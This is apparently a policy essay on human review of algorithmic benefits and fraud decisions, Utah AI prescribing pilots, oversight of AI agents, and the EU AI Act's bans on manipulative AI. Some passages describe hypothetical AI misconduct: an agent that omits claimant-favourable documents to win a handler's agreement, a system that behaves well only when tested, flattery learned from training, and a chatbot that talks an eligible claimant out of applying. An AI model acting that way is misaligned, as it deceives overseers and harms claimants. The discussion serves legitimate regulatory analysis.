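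These experiments may overstate how well a hurried reviewer catches errors. Experimenters need plenty of errors, so the machine is often wrong much more frequently than a working system would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If only one in fifty of a fraud score's flags were wrong, a handler might go a week without seeing a wrong one, and would be less prepared to catch the next.

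Participants also have no manager and no savings target. After their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness if the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. A handler at the benefits office may not find out either. If an honest claimant doesn't appeal, the refusal looks the same in the office's figures as one that stopped a fraud.

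The field studies avoid these problems but have others. Child welfare staff expect a missed case to end in a child's injury, which gives them a strong reason to check a low score. A benefits handler who wrongly confirms a fraud flag may never hear about the case again. The Allegheny result might therefore not hold in other offices, even those with equally good records.

Still, in both the laboratory and the field, people improve on a machine when they know something relevant that it doesn't and are good enough at the task to use that knowledge. This matters for the fraud score. The hotline staff had the call itself and the correct records, and the people who classified birds were better at it than the AI. The people who judged hotel reviews had only the same text as the AI, and they made the results worse.

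A handler who rechecks a flag using only the fields the model used is in much the same position as the people with the hotel reviews. If most flags are right, the handler could easily do more harm than good. Calling the claimant could supply information those fields leave out.

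## What would make oversight work better?

An agency whose reviewers miss errors can try to improve the review or reconsider whether to use the system. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments have relied on human review to avoid the second option.

### A reviewer as an excuse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required an agency, before adopting a system, to test whether its staff could oversee it. Green thinks most would fail such a test, because people are bad at judging which of an algorithm's outputs are wrong.

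Green also objects that the promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Green similarly argues that an office that expects its staff to override a score often should fix the score or stop using it.

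The reviewer also takes the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system, Green considers them more responsible than the officers.

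*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the same pattern in older technology. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and the reading that operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

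Elish's point about autopilots is the most relevant to the AI Act. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. Article 14 carries a similar risk, because it requires providers to make oversight possible. If a vendor's fraud score wrongly flags a claimant, the vendor can blame the case handler for not pressing the override button.

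Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The big welfare scandals also came to light slowly, and the Dutch one brought down a government. A handler is probably most at risk of blame when a single case makes the news, such as a family losing its home after the handler confirmed a false flag.

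### Justify the system first

Green wants the agency to bear the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to publish a report answering two questions.

One question is whether an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can mostly automate the decision. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

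The agency must also show that its staff can do the oversight it proposes. Green suggests first testing members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the City Council has discussed it in public and approved it.

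Green's standard goes well beyond the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires a benefits office to describe its oversight but not to show that it works or get anyone's approval. Amsterdam came closer to Green's standard with Smart Check, because it tested the model on real applications and stopped when the results were poor.

Of the proposal's two parts, publishing the test results would help more than requiring approval by elected politicians, because outsiders could check the results. The Australian Cabinet approved the measures that became Robodebt after reading a proposal that falsely described them, and a city council could be misled in the same way. Small municipalities would struggle to run the tests themselves, so vendors would have to do most of the testing. Each office could then repeat a short version with its own handlers.

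### Why keep the reviewer?

Green doesn't want algorithms to run alone. If a benefits office allowed that, an honest claimant's only protection against a false flag would be to complain afterwards. Green points out two problems with this, both of which arose in Michigan: many people lack the means or knowledge to complain, and a remedy may arrive long after the harm.

Some of the evidence has also improved since Green wrote. In the randomised child protection trial, injuries fell when workers had an algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms.

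Reviewers can be useful even if they correct few errors. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites work by Crootof and colleagues on the roles people play in automated systems, such as justifying decisions, answering for them or deliberately slowing the process down. A claimant who can reach a handler may get a reason for the refusal or be able to explain that the second "change of address" was a typing error.

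These are arguments for a reviewer who does something, not for a signature that only gets the office around Article 22.

### What can a handler check in four minutes?

Suppose a benefits office has four handlers who each spend seven hours a day on reviews, and its system flags 400 claims a day. The handlers have 4 × 7 × 60 = 1,680 minutes between them, or 4.2 minutes per claim. If meetings and training take one of each handler's seven hours, they have 3.6 minutes per claim.

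The times below are guesses, but they are probably of the right order:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the score and the main reasons for it | 30 seconds |
| Compare the stated income with a payslip | 1 minute |
| Write a short reason for the decision | 1 minute |
| Look through the claimant's earlier claims | 2 minutes |
| Ring the employer | 8 minutes |
| Read a twelve-page medical report | 12 minutes |

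After the first three tasks, the handler has 1.7 minutes left, which isn't enough for any of the others. So the handler mostly sees the same information the model used, and people rarely improve on a good model in that position.

If a proper review takes 24 minutes, the office needs 23 handlers to review 400 flagged claims. Its four handlers can properly review 70, so the office could flag only the 70 most suspicious claims and pay the other 330.

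Suppose 40% of the 400 daily flags are unfounded and hurried handlers clear half of those. Then 80 honest people a day lose their claims. If only 20% of the top 70 flags are unfounded and unhurried handlers clear nine in ten of those, one or two honest people a day lose theirs. But the top 70 include only 56 of the 240 fraudulent claims, and the office would pay the other 184 without looking at them.

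Managers who find that unacceptable could hire more handlers, but they shouldn't keep all 400 flags and count on four people to protect the 160 honest claimants who were flagged. Protected time means that the office sets a minimum time per file and limits the number of flags to what the handlers can review at that pace. If a handler is ill, the system flags fewer claims that day.

### Five ways to improve a review

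Of the changes to the review itself, having handlers judge each claim before they see its score has the most direct experimental support. It reduced overreliance in a 2021 experiment, and Green also considers it promising. It is harder to arrange in a benefits office than in a laboratory, because handlers know the system flagged the claims in their queue. The office could mix in unflagged claims, but if it adds 20 to 400 flagged ones, a handler who assumes every claim was flagged will be right 95% of the time. With only 70 flags a day, the office would have time to review a more even mixture. It could at least hide the exact score and the factors that raised it until the handler has recorded a first opinion.

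The office can also use those unflagged claims to test the score. If it picks them at random and handlers find fraud in them almost as often as in the flagged ones, the score is close to worthless. The random sample also shows whose fraud the system misses. The office should pay these claimants first and check afterwards, so that nobody waits for money because they were picked at random.

The office can also plant fictional claims with known answers, as airports do with fictional threats on X-ray screens. If it plants five wrongly flagged claims a day, it has 50 results after two working weeks. If the handlers clear 30 of them, their measured success rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is accurate enough to reveal a serious problem in the office, but each handler has seen only 12 or 13 of the claims, which is too few to rank individuals. Planted claims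 also keep handlers used to seeing wrong flags when real ones are rare. But they test only how well handlers read documents, unless the office also has someone play the employer when handlers call.

Twenty random claims and five planted ones would reduce the time available for each file by about 15 seconds, which seems a small loss for finding out whether the review works.

Override rates are easy to collect but, as with VioGén, hard to interpret. Green recommends checking overrides for racial disparities, which an overall rate would hide. An office can learn more if a second person who doesn't know what the handler decided rechecks a random selection of files, including ones where the handler agreed with the system.

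How managers use the audit also matters. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that organisations penalise the person who overrides the system. The opinion piece offers little evidence for this, but the Polish employment offices where managers discouraged overrides are an example. An office that requires a written reason for every override should also require one for every confirmation.

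There is less direct evidence for giving reviewers authority and time than for the other measures, though it is hard to see how the others could work without them. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have. For example, a handler may be able to spot a false flag but lack the power to release the payment without a supervisor's signature.

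### Utah: less review as evidence builds up

An AI prescribing pilot that started in Utah in October 2026 reduces human review in stages. An app from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults, choosing only from preapproved options. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a plan in which a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. For the next 400 patients, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

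The company's own account differs in some details. *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (Leib, 2026) reports that two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, and that the final sample is 10% a month. Physicians also review every case involving a side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

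These conditions are a big improvement on an office that promises "human review" indefinitely and never measures it, but meeting them is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. When no serious harm occurs in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. This may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be a weak basis for automating a more dangerous drug.

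The agreement target isn't demanding either. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations before the pilot. The agreement rate also overstates accuracy if physicians see the app's choice before making their own.

The last stage can find patterns but will miss most individual mistakes. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are seriously wrong. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. After three months the chance is 79%, but by then 15 patients have received a bad prescription. The extra review of side effects matters because it doesn't depend on chance.

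An earlier Utah pilot shows how officials can cite human review to defend an AI system. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it went live. They argued that every renewal needs a clinical judgment about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal.

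That is a good answer about the current phase, but the board was also worried about the next one. The argument resembles the kind Green describes, because the reviewer's presence became the reason not to stop the pilot, although the plan is to remove the reviewer from most cases. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, also objects that human review in such pilots becomes intermittent. However, the state can cancel the pilot, and it has not rushed. About three months in, every renewal still needed a practitioner's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and the clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

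A benefits office could copy the stages for payments, with handlers approving the first few hundred automatic payments, reviewing later ones after they are made, and then checking only a sample. It shouldn't do the same for refusals, because a claimant who is wrongly refused may miss the rent before anyone checks the file, whereas a patient whose acne cream doesn't work can message a physician and try another. In the EU, the office would also need a law that authorises the automated decisions.

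The office would have to go back to the first stage whenever the vendor substantially changes the model. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it got at the start.

### Reviewing cases or answering for the system

Some regulators now give less weight to the individual reviewer. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, think keeping overall accountability may be more important. In a benefits office, this would mean a named senior official answers for the share of honest claimants who lose money, and has the power to change the threshold, hire handlers or switch off the score.

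There is a good case for this, because the senior official, not the handler with 4.2 minutes, controls nearly everything that determines whether the review works. Many faults, such as Smart Check's bias, are also invisible in a single file.

Even an office that deserves praise for reducing wrongful refusals of claims from 5% to 1% might have refused someone whose employer would have confirmed the payslip in a two-minute call. A manager who looks only at statistics won't find that person. Crick therefore wants notice, reasons, challenge and redress treated as parts of the system, alongside monitoring and the power to intervene.

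The office needs both a senior official to limit the number of flags and handlers to review them. The limit has to come first, because handlers can't do a proper review when there are too many flags. If money is short, it makes sense to focus individual review on decisions that take something away from people.

### When an agent takes thousands of actions

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, make it harder to review everything. Suppose an agent handles 5,000 claims a day and takes ten actions on each, such as requesting a document, checking a tax record or sending a letter. Four handlers reviewing all 50,000 actions would have about two seconds for each.

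Another AI system could review all of the agent's actions, and overworked reviewers may use one whether or not the office has approved it. McClune mentions contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI and lost their jobs for using AI to do it. An automated checker may help choose which actions a person should see. But if it is built on the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistakes, so the office should test it with planted errors too.

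Limiting what the agent can do would be safer. The office could let it pay claims and gather records but not refuse a claim or hold a payment. The agent could still propose refusals, but only as many as the four handlers can properly review, which is 70 a day. The office could also have the agent stopped automatically if it sends far more letters than usual, since one mistake can reach thousands of people before anybody opens a file.

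Even then, checking only the final decision may be too late. If the agent sends a request for payslips to an old address, the claimant won't reply, and the handler will see "no response to request for evidence" in the file. Refusing the claim will then look reasonable. The handler can catch the mistake only if the screen also shows where the agent sent the letter and which addresses the office had on record.

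## What does the ban on manipulative AI forbid?

Case handlers can only protect people whose claims reach them. Suppose a benefits office's chatbot talks an eligible woman into withdrawing her application. The office hasn't refused her anything, so no handler has a decision to review, and she may never learn that she was entitled to the money. Article 5 of the AI Act addresses this kind of harm through two bans. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception of anyone, while Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

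The fullest explanation of both is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission approved the text on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. But its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) says the guidelines would take effect only on formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) reports that the Commission adopted them in July, so for almost six months companies and authorities had to obey the bans with only a draft to explain them. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission calls its examples "merely indicative".

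Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions are all met:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
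4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the resulting harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this link as a fifth condition. The first condition covers selling a system as well as using it, so both the chatbot's vendor and the benefits office could break the ban.

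### Three kinds of technique

The Act defines none of the three techniques, so the definitions come from the European Commission.

A subliminal technique influences people in a way they don't consciously notice. Examples include text that flashes past too quickly to read and speech hidden under other sounds. The Commission also includes "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to one thing so that the user overlooks another. That stretches the meaning of "subliminal", since what the user overlooks may be in plain view, but it probably makes little practical difference because the same trick could also count as manipulative.

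Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to change someone's behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. They typically exploit a cognitive bias or a psychological weakness. A system might play background sounds that make users anxious, or use personal data to write the message that a particular person will find hardest to resist. The EU AI Act's *Recital 29* includes techniques that people are aware of but "are not able to control or resist", so telling users that a system is trying to influence them isn't a complete defence.

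Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. One of the European Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam. The Act separately requires providers to make sure chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine, and deployers to label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). These notices reduce the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that a labelled system may still deceive people badly enough to break the ban.

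A chatbot that "hallucinates", producing false information without anyone intending it, may not be using a deceptive technique if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. This leniency doesn't extend to systems intended for or used in sensitive contexts, such as health, education and elections. The Commission doesn't mention benefits there, but advice about the money someone lives on seems at least as sensitive as advice about a school course. A warning such as "This assistant can make mistakes" may therefore not be enough for a benefits office.

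### A decision the person would not otherwise have made

To impair someone's judgment "appreciably", a technique must substantially reduce their ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. The woman who withdrew her application would therefore have needed to know that she could continue with it, what she might gain, and what she would lose by withdrawing.

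The regulator must then compare what she did with what she would have done without the technique. For this comparison, the Commission borrows from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main consumer law against misleading and aggressive selling. Authorities applying that directive consider how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. Under the AI Act, regulators would consider the average member of the group the system affects.

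The effect on the average visitor is a less useful test when a chatbot tells each visitor something different. If the chatbot has learned that one person responds to fear and another to flattery, the messages it gives them may not work on the average visitor. In such cases the Commission lets regulators examine the effect on a specific individual.

The Commission also believes that a regulator can act before anyone has taken a different decision, if there is enough evidence that the system is capable of causing one. The wording of the article supports this only partly. The phrase "reasonably likely" applies to the harm, whereas the technique must have the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour, "thereby causing them to take a decision". Intervening before the first victim makes sense when distortion is the system's objective, but when it is only an effect, a company could argue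 that someone must actually have decided differently. The Commission's reading fits a law meant to prevent harm, but a company could cite the Commission's own view that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. According to the European Commission, whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, whether it adds to other harms, how vulnerable the victims are, and whether it lasts or is hard to reverse. Bruises normally don't count as significant harm, but serious injury, suicide and heavy financial loss do.

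A claimant who loses two days because a chatbot misled her about a form, and then receives full back payment, has probably not suffered significant harm. If the chatbot misleads her into giving up housing support and her landlord evicts her, she almost certainly has. Many cases will fall between these two, and a sum that is trivial for one household may be what another needs for food that month.

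Regulators should also consider whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. Companies aren't responsible for events outside their control, such as a user becoming depressed because of something in their private life unrelated to the system.

Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to "another person" as well as to the person deceived, so the ban could protect human oversight itself. Suppose an AI agent prepares claim files, and its developers trained it by rewarding it whenever a case handler agreed with its recommendation. If it learned to leave out documents that favoured the claimant, it would be deceiving the handler and harming the claimant. The European Commission gives a similar example of a system that detects when it is being tested, behaves well during the test, and then resumes the unwanted behaviour. Such a system evades human oversight,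 and the ban may cover it if significant harm is reasonably likely.

Automation bias alone wouldn't trigger the ban. A handler who trusts an honestly presented fraud score too much is making a mistake, but the system isn't using any of the three techniques.

### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability someone has because of their age, disability, or "specific social or economic situation", even if they use no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The system must still have the objective or effect of materially distorting that person's behaviour, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

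The text also doesn't require proof that the system appreciably impaired an informed decision. The European Commission explains that the people this ban protects already have a reduced capacity to make such decisions and can't defend themselves as other adults might. That description is rather sweeping, since it would cover an unemployed accountant, but leaving out the requirement helps the people protected because a regulator has one less thing to prove.

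The Commission's example of exploiting age is a toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Its example for disability is a therapeutic chatbot that steers people with mental disabilities towards expensive medical products. A website that a blind person can't use does not exploit their blindness, although it may break other laws.

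The third category is the most important for people who depend on benefits. The Commission says it mainly covers long-term circumstances, such as extreme poverty, but that temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status may also count. Many people who claim unemployment, disability or old-age benefits would therefore qualify because of the same circumstances that entitle them to the money. A company that knows who is claiming can use that information to identify vulnerable people without searching further.

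One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in desperate financial trouble. A lender might also use AI to find people who are waiting for their first benefit payment. Suppose a man with a monthly income of €900 borrows €300 to get through the wait and must repay €450. The €150 charge would annoy a well-paid borrower, but the repayment takes half of this man's monthly income. His poverty helps to prove two elements of the ban because it makes him easier to target and the harm more serious.

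Article 5(1)(b) does not cover every personal weakness. It excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone can have them, although a system that exploits them might break Article 5(1)(a). The ban also does not cover advertisers who target people by phone model or how often they travel, even though both are related to income.

A system that is biased by accident doesn't automatically exploit the people it disadvantages. But the Commission would treat it as exploitation if a provider or deployer knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in a specific socio-economic situation and that significant harm is reasonably likely, but does nothing about it. A benefits office that kept using a fraud score it knew to be discriminatory could count as exploiting claimants. It would probably still not break the ban, because claimants never interact with the score. The high-risk rules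 and equality law are better suited to that problem.

If a practice could fall under both bans, the Commission would look at its dominant feature. Article 5(1)(a) applies if the technique works regardless of who the target is, and Article 5(1)(b) applies if the system targets one of the protected groups.

### Why nobody has to intend the manipulation

Both bans cover systems with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the distortion. The European Commission goes further and includes systems that manipulate people even when nobody intended them to.

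AI systems can learn to manipulate people even if no one designed them to. One common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly. If raters prefer flattering answers, or confident answers that happen to be wrong, the model may learn flattery or false confidence. A ban that depended on intent would exempt such a system even if its developers had been careless.

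The ban can apply even when the provider meant well. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits. If it exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water, and one of them has a heart attack, the system falls under the ban because the provider did not take adequate steps to prevent a foreseeable result.

The ban refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but a technique that a model picked up by accident is hard to describe as purposeful. The Commission answers that a technique can "objectively" aim to influence people, whatever anyone intended, and that an AI system can pursue implicit objectives of its own. It also treats "deceptive techniques" as a separate category that need not be purposeful, although grammatically "purposefully" could apply to both.

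The recitals give the Commission some support, but perhaps less than it needs. Sax, writing on manipulation in European consumer law, takes recital 29 to mean that the provider's intention doesn't matter as long as the practice results in harm. But a court could still require an intention to manipulate people without requiring an intention to harm them. The word "effect" would still have a use under that reading, because it could cover a company that deliberately exploits a bias to keep people chatting for longer, without meaning to bring about the decision that harms them.

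The ban doesn't require intent to manipulate, but this doesn't make providers liable for everything their systems output. The Commission doesn't consider a system to be using a purposefully manipulative technique if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against likely significant harm.

### Where persuasion ends

An office that wants claimants to report a new job on time has to influence them somehow, and most ways of doing so are lawful. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by whether people can see the influence and decide freely how to respond to it. Several of its examples come in pairs:

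| Lawful | Manipulative or exploitative |
|---|---|
| Recommending products through a transparent system that users can control | Steering users towards a choice with images they can't consciously perceive |
| Analysing customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to give better support | Secretly inferring emotions to offer a higher price when someone is most likely to buy |
| A bank using a client's age or financial situation to protect and support vulnerable clients | Targeting older people with unnecessary insurance or deceptive investment schemes |

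The ban allows a language course to use subliminal techniques if the learner knows about them and has freely agreed. It also allows psychological treatment that follows medical standards and has the patient's explicit consent.

The Commission adds that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, whereas persuasion benefits both sides, but this difference is a poor test by itself. Plenty of honest advertising benefits only the seller, and recital 29 accepts that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising aren't harmful manipulation in themselves. A hidden technique can also benefit the person it works on. The Commission leaves a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking outside the ban because it isn't likely to cause significant harm, not because it counts those techniques as persuasion.

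Openness and accuracy seem to be the more reliable tests. The office's chatbot may well frighten a claimant by writing, "If you don't report your new job, you may have to repay €600", but this is persuasion if the figure is right and she can check the rule. "You have two hours left to withdraw without a penalty" is deceptive if there is no deadline and no penalty, even if the chatbot phrases it kindly.

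Compliance with other laws also counts in a company's favour. The Commission considers a provider that meets its data protection duties more likely to be persuading people lawfully. Compliance is reasonable evidence of good practice, but it doesn't prove that the persuasion is lawful, because a company could handle personal data lawfully and still use it to write a dishonest message.

### How the text grew

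The Commission's 2021 proposal was much narrower in most respects. Mougenot, Deterding and You report the criticism that "subliminal techniques" was too narrow a term for the manipulation that worried lawmakers. A chatbot that tells an outright lie, for example, is not using a subliminal technique. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to unintended effects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the references to economic harm and to people's social or economic situation also came from Parliament.

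| | Proposal of 2021 | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques in the first ban | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Link to behaviour | The system is used "in order to" distort it | Distortion is the objective or the effect |
| Vulnerabilities in the second ban | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, social or economic situation |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Any significant harm, including financial |
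| Likelihood of harm | Likely | Reasonably likely |

The loan aimed at the man waiting for his benefit would have fallen outside the 2021 version for two separate reasons, because it didn't list unemployment as a vulnerability or debt as a harm.

Lawmakers did make the ban harder for regulators to apply in one way. The proposal required physical or psychological harm, but the final text also requires the harm to be significant. A system that caused many people mild distress might have been banned under the first draft but probably isn't under the final text.

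### Does the ban leave most manipulation lawful?

The Future of Privacy Forum says the threshold for both bans is high and some of the elements are highly subjective. It particularly doubts the Commission's view that subliminal techniques can include ones that shape people's values and opinions, since it is hard to tell why someone came to hold an opinion. A company also has to work out the meaning of "manipulative", "vulnerabilities" and "significant harm" from guidelines that leave nearly everything to case-by-case assessment.

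Article 5's harm threshold probably excludes more practices than its vague wording does. Suppose a shop secretly infers its customers' moods and charges 200,000 of them €15 extra when they are least likely to resist, gaining €3 million. The European Commission considers the number of victims relevant to whether harm is significant, but also writes that the individual effects "should be always material and significant". An extra €15 is neither for most people. So the Commission's example of hidden emotional pricing may well be manipulation that Article 5 doesn't forbid.

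The usual reply is that Article 5 is meant for the worst cases and that other laws deal with the rest. Consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to use "dark patterns", which are interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices they don't want to make. Data protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that European data protection authorities consider dark patterns a breach of that duty. The shop could therefore be breaking two or three of these laws even if it complies with the AI Act.

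The Forum points out that Article 5 might not apply to using profiling to target voters, because this could have a significant effect on them without causing significant harm. But a separate EU regulation on political advertising requires people's explicit consent before anyone uses their data to target them online, and forbids profiling based on sensitive data.

This answer is fairly good for shops and platforms but weaker for the benefits office. Consumer law regulates traders, and an authority that awards benefits isn't normally trading with the people who claim them. The ban on dark patterns covers online platforms, and the office's own website generally isn't one. That leaves data protection law and national administrative law. Data protection law would help a claimant if the chatbot used her file to mislead her, but it may do little for a visitor who gives no personal details, asks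 a general question and leaves wrongly believing she can't apply.

The European Commission presents the AI Act's wider reach as an advantage over consumer law, since the bans protect people in any setting, not just when they buy something. The harm threshold therefore matters more when the manipulator is a public body, because fewer other laws cover cases below it. But claimants live on so little that harm to them should often reach the threshold more easily than harm to the shop's customers.

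A single practice can also break several laws at once, and lawmakers haven't fully clarified how those laws interact. The Future of Privacy Forum wants further guidance on how the AI Act's bans relate to the rules on manipulative design in data protection and platform law.

### The bans added in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI left the two manipulation bans unchanged but added two other bans to the same article, effective 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces their wording. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material.

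The new points also use the word "manipulates", but there it means altering a picture or recording, whether or not this changes anyone's decisions. According to Cuatrecasas, an edit doesn't count if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown.

The bans cover more than "nudification" apps, which are built to undress people in photographs. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that they also apply to any system whose use can produce such material in a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible way, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The provider of a general image generator therefore needs safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. A one-off result that nobody can reproduce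 shouldn't break the ban.

The Council and the European Parliament added these bans to the Commission's proposal of November 2025. They are much easier to apply than the manipulation ban. A regulator has to establish what the system produces and, for adults, whether the person consented. It doesn't have to show that the images changed anyone's decision or caused significant harm, because lawmakers evidently took the harm for granted. Some questions about safeguards remain, and the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports.

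### Texas and Kazakhstan

Texas uses intent as its main test. Section 552.052 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

The well-being chatbot that drove a user to a heart attack would be lawful under that section, because its developers wanted him to be healthy. A system that deliberately tricked benefit claimants into ruinous loans would also be lawful, because taking out a bad loan is neither a crime nor self-harm in the statute's physical sense. State representative Capriglione originally proposed a second ban in *H.B. No. 149*, on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices, but the chapter Texas enacted omits it. The state's general law on deceptive trade practices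 still exists, so the gap in protection is probably smaller for customers than for people dealing with an agency.

An advantage of the Texan version is that developers can tell fairly easily whether they are aiming to make people hurt themselves, and don't need guidelines to explain what "appreciably impairing" means. But the section doesn't cover manipulation that a model learns by itself, which may be the most likely kind.

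Kazakhstan's rule looks more like the EU's. Its law *On Artificial Intelligence* was enacted in November 2025 and entered into force on 18 January 2026, according to Khamidullina. In the translation on zakonpravo.kz, Article 17 prohibits creating or operating AI systems that use "subconscious, manipulative or other methods" to influence people's behaviour. The words "or other" leave the list of techniques open, while the EU's list is limited to three. Kazakhstan's ban also applies earlier, from the creation of the system, while the EU's applies when someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.

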